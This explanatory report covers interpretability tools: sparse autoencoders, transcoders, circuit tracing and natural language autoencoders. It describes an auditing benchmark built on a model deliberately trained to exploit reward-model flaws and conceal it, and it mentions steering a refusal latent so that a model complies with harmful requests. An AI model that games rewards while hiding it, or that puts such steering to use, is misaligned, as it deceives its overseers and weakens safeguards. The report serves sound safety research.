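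When a feature persists across layers, single-layer tools represent it with a separate latent in each one. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers, so one latent can represent the feature across them. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the residual stream at the four chosen layers. Each latent reads from one of these layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones, which stops the dictionary from using later activations to explain earlier ones. In the 27B model, for example, a latent that reads at layer 40 can help reconstruct layers 40 and 53, but not layers 16 and 31.

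Cross-layer transcoders apply the same rule to MLP layers, and to all of them. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} z_k + b_ℓ

so every layer needs a separate decoder for each layer that it writes to. The 1B model has 26 layers and needs 351 decoders, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. This growth limits the tool to small models, and Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B sizes. Even there, it saved time by building the starting weights from single-layer models that it had already trained, leaving out latents that closely resembled one chosen from an earlier layer.

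### Feature absorption and the Matryoshka loss

The second release is also meant to correct a flaw called feature absorption, which makes a latent look more reliable than it is. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this flaw in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent responded to that name instead.

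The sparsity penalty causes this. Ideally, "Lily" would activate two latents, one for "female" and one for the name. But if the Lily latent's direction already includes the "female" direction, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction with half the penalty. The "female" latent is then active on female names except Lily, and someone who reads its top examples will probably not notice the gap. If a latent for deception has similar gaps, the cases it misses could be the ones a researcher is looking for.

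Larger dictionaries suffer more, since they have more room for specialised latents. Bussmann and colleagues' remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. The autoencoder must reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger and larger groups that contain it:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and L_aux is the extra term that revives dead latents. In their main experiment, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the "female" latent is among the first 2,048 and the Lily latent isn't. The smallest group has to reconstruct "Lily" without its special latent, so the general one has to stay on.

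The researchers tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents. On a task where latents should identify a token's first letter, they measured absorption, which is how often a letter's latent failed to activate because a latent for one particular token activated instead. The absorption rate was 0.05 with the Matryoshka loss and 0.49 with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents differ between tokens. The Matryoshka version explained 70% of the variation in activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, it improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. That makes it a sensible choice for a release with dictionaries of 262,144 latents and more.

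Spelling tasks are easy to score but far from the concepts that matter for safety. Google DeepMind used "a version of" the Matryoshka loss, and its technical paper gives no absorption rate for the new dictionaries. The paper lists as an open question whether the method resolves feature splitting, a related problem where a general latent breaks up into specialised ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the Matryoshka loss doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same latents. Outsiders can examine this because Gemma Scope 2 includes, for some settings, dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point.

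### Using a dictionary to study refusal

A researcher studying how the chat version of Gemma 3 4B comes to refuse a request first has to choose a dictionary. For studying and steering a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream autoencoders at four chosen layers (9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model), and suggests that a width of 262k with medium L0 will suit most people. Layer 17, halfway through the model, is a reasonable place to start. For circuits, Google DeepMind recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, perhaps at the 16k width because the computation grows quickly. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, includes short code for loading a dictionary into SAELens.

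There are two ways to find a candidate latent. One is to search Neuronpedia's automatically written explanations for a word such as "refusal", using a search box like the one on its *gemma-3-27b* page. This takes seconds but depends on the quality of the explanations. The other is to run the model on, say, 100 requests that it refuses and 100 similar ones that it answers, then rank the latents by the difference in their average values. The two sets need to cover similar topics. If the refused requests are about weapons and the others are about cooking, the top latent may simply respond to weapons.

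Next, the researcher reads the texts that activate the latent, including those that activate it weakly, and tries new ones. A latent for refusal should activate whether the model declines because of privacy, medical risk or something else. It should stay off when the model answers a harmless question that sounds dangerous, like how to kill a process on a computer. If the latent doesn't activate on one category of refusals, that could be a sign of absorption.

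Deception needs a different check, because a latent that activates on novels about liars might have nothing to do with the model's own honesty. The researcher could ask the model a question it normally answers correctly and instruct it to lie. If the latent tracks the model's own deception, it should activate on that lie, but not on an honest mistake or a story in which someone else lies.

For the steering test, the researcher adds the latent's decoder direction, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations while it writes its reply. The latent's values on ordinary text show roughly how large α should be. A positive α should make the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative one should make it comply with some harmful ones. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the model may stop refusing only for that reason.

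Comparing the latent's direction with two others shows whether the dictionary has contributed anything. The first is a random direction of the same length, which should have little effect on refusals. The second is the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones, which takes minutes to compute and needs no autoencoder. If the second direction steers as well as the latent, the latent may still help to explain the behaviour, but it isn't needed to control it. Lieberum and colleagues listed this comparison among the open problems when they released the first dictionaries.

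### What the releases cost to make

For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk. The smallest autoencoders trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Activations from 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Autoencoders are so shallow that training one on the 9B model can use more than a gibibyte of data per second, so the team built shared servers that supplied the same data to several training jobs.

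Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. The parameters are the weights of the autoencoders, transcoders and multi-layer tools, and don't include Gemma's own weights. A trillion parameters at 32-bit precision would fill only 4 terabytes, so they can't account for most of the stored data. The announcement doesn't break the figure down, but the rest is probably activations, as in the first release.

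The size of one dictionary makes the trillion easier to picture. Taking the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B to be 5,376 numbers wide, an autoencoder with 262,144 latents has:

- encoder weights: 262,144 × 5,376 = 1,409,286,144
- decoder weights: the same number again
- offsets and thresholds: 262,144 + 262,144 + 5,376 = 529,664

The dictionary has 2,819,101,952 parameters in total, roughly a tenth as many as the model it describes. The sets that cover every layer include 620 dictionaries of this width for the 27B base model (two sparsity levels for each of three autoencoder sites and two kinds of transcoder, at each of 62 layers). Together they would have more than 1.5 trillion parameters, so "over 1 trillion" is either a very loose lower bound or a count that leaves out some versions.

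Google DeepMind hasn't given a cost in dollars, but the published training speed allows a rough estimate of what a university group would pay. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, older Google processors, took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations to train a dictionary of 131,072 latents. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes the eight chips about 24 hours. If the timing refers to Gemma 2 9B, the 27B dictionary needs three times as much computation, or about 590 chip-hours, because it has twice as many latents and its vectors are 1.5 times as long.

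The rest of the estimate assumes that the group also trains on 8 billion tokens, that a current data-centre GPU does the work of six TPUv3 chips, and that the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. Training then takes about 100 GPU-hours per dictionary. Running Gemma 3 27B over the text to produce the activations takes up to 310 more GPU-hours, depending on how deep the layer is, but several dictionaries can share one run.

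| What the group trains for Gemma 3 27B (base) | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 262k dictionary at the middle layer | 250 | $600 |
| One 262k residual-stream dictionary at each of the four chosen layers | 670 | $1,700 |
| All the dictionaries that cover every layer | 72,000 | $180,000 |

The last row assumes that the group works through the model one layer at a time and regenerates the activations for each layer. Lieberum and colleagues found that on Google's systems, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. With rented storage, regenerating them could be cheaper. Activations from one site in one layer of the 27B model would fill about 170 terabytes, which would cost $3,400 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte, while regenerating them would cost less than $800.

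Adding the base versions of the four smaller models would roughly double the cost. Chat versions, crosscoders, failed runs and salaries would add more, and salaries might well be the largest item, given how much engineering the project required. As a check on the scale, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that would cost somewhat more than $100,000 at the same prices.

On these figures, a university group could train a few dictionaries for a 27B model from an ordinary research budget, but it would need a large grant to cover every layer. A study of one behaviour at one layer could therefore have gone ahead without Gemma Scope 2, though it would have taken some money and a few weeks' work. Circuit tracing usually needs a transcoder for every layer, so few academic groups could have attempted it on a model this size if they'd had to train the transcoders themselves.

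## How do Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools work, and how do they differ from what Anthropic uses itself?

A researcher can use a dictionary to see which latents are active on a prompt, but not which of them led to the answer or what activated them. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic presented in two papers in March 2025, is a method for working this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The core calculation extends one from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda).

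### Replacing the MLP layers

The method needs transcoders for every MLP layer. Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to later layers as well as their own. The team trained them for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and for Haiku, with up to 30 million. Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

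Here a_i is the value of latent i, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of the directions it writes, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty, unlike an L1 penalty, hardly shrinks latents that are already strongly active.

The researchers then run the language model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the real MLP outputs, and call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the two models disagreed too often for the replacement to be a simple substitute for the original.

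### Matching the original on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record how far each MLP output differs from the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token. They add these differences back as constants to cancel the errors. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the model uses the denominators to rescale its vectors.

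The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge elsewhere.

Freezing attention and rescaling also simplifies the mathematics, because a signal then passes from one transcoder latent to a later one only through multiplication and addition. The only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold.

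### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is the amount that s adds to t's score:

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_{ℓ→ℓ_t} W_enc,t

In this formula:

- a_s is the source latent's value
- W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ} is the direction that it writes at layer ℓ
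- J_{ℓ→ℓ_t} is a matrix that describes how a vector travels from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token and layer, through the residual stream and the frozen attention
- W_enc,t is the direction that the target reads.

Suppose a "Texas" latent has a value of 3 and writes at two layers before a "say Austin" latent reads. If the terms inside the sum are 0.2 and 0.1, the edge is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the other incoming edges are 0.6 from a "say a capital" latent and −0.2 from an error term, the total score is 1.3. With a threshold of 1, the "say Austin" latent switches on with a value of 1.3. The graph divides each latent's score completely among its sources in this way, but some of those sources may be unexplained errors.

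One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a node, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active latents.

### Pruning and grouping

Haiku's largest transcoder has an average of 235 active latents per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

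B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The matrix A contains the direct effects, A² contains the effects through one intermediate node, and so on. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the predicted tokens and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

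The rest is manual work. A researcher reads the texts that activate each remaining latent, labels it, and merges latents that play the same role on the prompt into a "supernode". In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this task, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method could handle all the groupings they needed.

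### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate "say a capital" latents. Both paths lead to "say Austin" latents, which raise the score of the token "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised link at the same time.

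So far, this describes only the local replacement model. To test it on Haiku itself, the researchers change the values of a group of latents, usually to negative multiples of the originals. They calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and run the model from there.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely intact. With "say a capital" inhibited, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. Tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" identified the latents for California. When these were activated and the Texas latents inhibited, Haiku completed the original Dallas prompt with "Sacramento".

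With attention frozen, an experiment almost has to confirm a direct edge, because it applies the same weights that the researchers used to calculate the edge. The switch to Sacramento is good evidence because it shows that the model's answer also changes as predicted. But setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so the researchers used negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their latents capture only part of each mechanism.

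### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the people who developed the method, and their published case studies come from that quarter.

Many failures involve attention. A graph includes the information that attention moves between tokens, but it can't show why the model moved it, because the method freezes the attention patterns. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the graph for Haiku links the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out how the model matched the two "Aunts". Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that is active on tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was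 correct.

In other cases, the error terms hide the mechanism. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. The team couldn't trace the refusal to its cause because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Transcoders tend to predict a model's activity poorly on text unlike their training data. This is a serious weakness for safety research, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text.

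The graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter as much as active ones. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that switch off when it recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why these latents are off. Anthropic's team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional "Michael Batkin".

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict what happens inside the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graphs and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). They also perturbed the model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the two responses were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.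 Claims about two neighbouring steps in a graph are therefore safer than claims about a long chain of steps.

### The circuit-tracer library

With the March papers, Anthropic published advice on training transcoders and released open-source code for viewing graphs, but not for computing them. The code for computing graphs came out on 29 May 2025 as a library called circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library as members of the Anthropic Fellows program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The first models it supported were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

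*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes a library that takes only a few lines of code to use. The user names a model and a set of transcoders and enters a prompt. By default, the library builds a graph that explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph, opens it in a browser and lets the user change latents to test an explanation. Transcoders often take up much more space than the model, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk until it needs them. This allows Gemma 2 2B to run on a free Google Colab GPU.

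The developers repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They found latents for Texas and California, multiplied the Texas ones by −4 and set the California ones to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

The library doesn't train transcoders. Hanna and colleagues left training out because it is expensive and other software already does it, so the tool works only on models that already have a transcoder for every MLP layer. Google DeepMind produced these for Gemma 2 2B. The first graphs that visitors could generate on Neuronpedia applied Anthropic's method to a Google model, using the transcoders from Gemma Scope.

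More sets of transcoders have become available since then. The table shows the main ones listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* package page, which an outside developer uploaded in May 2026 from a copy of the code. Hanna and colleagues identify who trained most of these sets in their paper.

| Model | Type of transcoder | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer (426,000 or 2.5 million latents) | The library's developers |
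| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer | The library's developers |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | Per-layer | The library's developers |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Per-layer | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) |
| gpt-oss 20B | Cross-layer | Not stated |

Version 0.2, released in August 2025, added support for cross-layer transcoders. At the same time, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia's visitors could generate graphs for Qwen3 4B, on prompts of up to 64 tokens, and run interventions on Gemma in the browser. In his demonstration, inhibiting Gemma's "Texas" group changed the answer from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York.

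By April 2026, other groups were extending the tool. OpenMOSS, an open-source research group, addressed the missing attention circuits by adding a sparse replacement for the attention step. Lin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia can generate graphs with this replacement for Qwen3 1.7B. The graphs contain separate attention nodes, and for each one a user can see which pairs of latents made the model attend from one token to another. The "Aunt Sally" graph lacked this information, and so far Neuronpedia offers it for only one small model. Researchers at Meta also trained TopK transcoders, and one of the researchers helped Hanna add support for them to the library.

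Outsiders who use the hosted version often rely on automatic labels, which needed improvement. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a latent that is active just before the number 8. The older labelling method relied mainly on the tokens where a latent is active, and it labelled this one "citation numbers". Neuronpedia's newer method also uses the next token and labels the latent "say 8". Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from automatic labels too, but generally found human ones more reliable.

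### What other groups found

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that several groups had written their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire had built a version for internal use. Anthropic staff had helped other groups implement the method and co-wrote the review, so the replications aren't fully independent, although the groups used different code and models.

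Goodfire's contribution also shows how results can depend on the tool. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Using a cross-layer transcoder, Goodfire found latents that suppress numbers below 11 when the starting year ends in something close to 11, and others that favour large numbers whatever the year. It also found a latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. These findings differ somewhat from the earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that cross-layer transcoders can uncover interesting structure with little guidance, but may break a mechanism down differently from other tools.

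Addition raises a similar problem. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed. However, the joint review cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues that suggests language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of lookup tables. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement, so the graph may split one general rule into many special cases. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how a model adds in general.

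### Cross-layer or per-layer?

The first public version of circuit-tracer used a separate transcoder for each layer, while Anthropic's own graphs used cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on their 18-layer model, with 10 million latents each. One measure was the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced through the graph to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

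Cross-layer graphs are also easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph reduces to latents in the first layer. However, the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If the interaction really happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

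For the joint review, the groups trained a range of designs on GPT-2, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and tested them on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones for a given number of active latents, but Lindsey and colleagues wrote in the review that the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". The people who started with the public tool were therefore using a weaker but still useful version of the method.

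The review found that skip connections don't always improve circuit tracing, although Google DeepMind advises using the transcoders that have them. On GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. The reviewers think this is because a skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers as well as useful signals. On Llama 3.2 1B, the transcoders with skip connections did better overall. In another experiment, the groups trained transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's more closely. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. More accurate reconstructions or predictions don't guarantee a more complete graph, so anyone tracing circuits should measure completeness directly.

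### What Anthropic has that outsiders don't

Cost alone doesn't explain why the public tool began with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, which is roughly $500 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents, they estimate about 3,844 hours, which is roughly $9,600 at the same rate.

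The engineering is harder because all the layers and their many decoders have to train together, so larger models soon need more than one eight-GPU machine. The activations also take up a lot of storage. The joint review puts the total at more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with only a billion parameters, although it found that smaller, constantly refilled buffers also work.

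By mid-2026, outsiders had cross-layer transcoders for a few open models and per-layer ones for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents, 12 times as many as the larger public one for Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's graphs are still incomplete, since the Haiku transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best one on the much smaller research model. Anthropic also removed some of its internal analysis tools from the graph viewer before publishing it. These details about Anthropic's tools come from papers published in March 2025, and its methods may have changed since.

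The larger difference is in the models. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, latents for a possible final word such as "rabbit" can become active at the end of the first line, before the model starts the second. Changing those latents changes how the second line ends. Anthropic's team found these planning latents in about half of the poems it examined. The joint review acknowledges that the behaviour researchers have traced in small open models is often less "exciting" than this.

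Anthropic hasn't released transcoders for Haiku or any other Claude model, so outsiders can't repeat the Sacramento experiment on Haiku. The successful repeat on Gemma makes the method more credible and suggests that different models solve the problem in similar ways, but the specific claims about Haiku still rest on Anthropic's own experiments.

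## What do Anthropic's 2026 tools for reading activations do, and can outsiders check them?

Attribution graphs take a lot of manual work to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic released two tools whose output is in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. These outputs are much quicker to read than a graph, but fluent text can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

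### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the encoder and decoder of an ordinary autoencoder with two language models. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study. They handle one activation at a time:

1. The researchers take an activation h from the target's residual stream, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
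2. The first model, the activation verbalizer (AV), gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the software puts h, multiplied by a constant, where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second model, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only the explanation. It has the target's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned map that converts its last activation into an estimate of h.

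Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Training the two models

Unmodified copies of the target model can't serve as the verbalizer or the reconstructor. The verbalizer, for example, writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the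 reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's text as input and the true activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, which training can't adjust by tiny amounts. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. A separate penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

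L does not require the explanation to be true or even to be in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

To test whether the explanations reflect something Claude uses, the researchers edited them. One test reused a couplet from the circuit-tracing work, which Claude Opus 4.6 ends with "rabbit", as Haiku had. The explanation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

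That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Claude almost always gives an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. But Claude's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public API. Outsiders therefore can't easily reproduce even the behaviour that the steering changed.

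### The auditing benchmark

Anthropic's main test of practical value was an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training included made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

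The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across runs, the researchers gave it different combinations of tools for talking to the model, searching its training data, and reading its activations with a sparse autoencoder or an NLA. They trained both on general text, without the Oxford documents. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model flaws, not just list odd behaviours.

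According to Anthropic's announcement, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

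Several details of the design favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information from the Oxford documents, and the sparse autoencoder had no comparable advantage. An explanation that names the study might come partly from those weights. The researchers also chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, but real auditors wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

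The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the first-stage training data, which led them to the Oxford documents almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. Even in the best condition without training data, about 85% of investigations failed. An NLA can reveal a motive that other tools miss, but an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden motive.

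### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

NLA explanations often contain what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations, which are false statements about the text that the target model has just read. For example, one explanation wrongly described a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical chronicle. Anyone with the passage can catch this mistake, but a false claim that the model intends to deceive someone is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

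Suppose the verbalizer mentions the chronicle whenever an activation comes from a passage on Joseon history. The reconstructor learns what "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" usually goes with and rebuilds the activation accurately, so the pair earns a high reward even though the claim is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

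Earlier evidence from a similar method supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a method that Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic. His system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev read the retrieval score mainly as a sign that the system could convert activations to text and back.

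Anthropic's paper partly answers this objection. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the two models probably weren't using a hidden code. But the false claim about the chronicle would survive translation too, so this test doesn't separate true descriptions from false ones. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim reliably.

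Anthropic advises users to read for themes and to put more trust in claims that recur over several tokens, since thematic and recurring claims were more often true in its tests. It also recommends confirming important findings with another method. The tests checked claims about the input text, and nobody has shown that the advice works equally well for claims about a model's beliefs or intentions.

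In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. Suppose one explanation fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess for each explanation is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1, so the two earn the same reward despite meaning different things. The researchers instead train the verbalizer with an estimate of how likely the real activation is, given the explanation. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, their version stayed as useful as the original and limited the growth of confabulation during training. Anthropic had found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat on its models, so the problem may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

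### What outsiders can do with the released NLAs

Anthropic released the training code and trained pairs for four open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia hosts the pairs for the two largest. At Neuronpedia's default limit, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Running the released pairs privately avoids the limit but still requires generating hundreds of tokens for each activation.

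The hosted pairs read layer 41 of Gemma and layer 53 of Llama, both about two-thirds of the way through the model. At the same relative depth, the NLA missed the reward-model motive in Anthropic's benchmark. Outsiders have to train another pair to read an earlier layer. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, this stage costs about $1,400, which a university group could afford if it had access to 16 GPUs at once.

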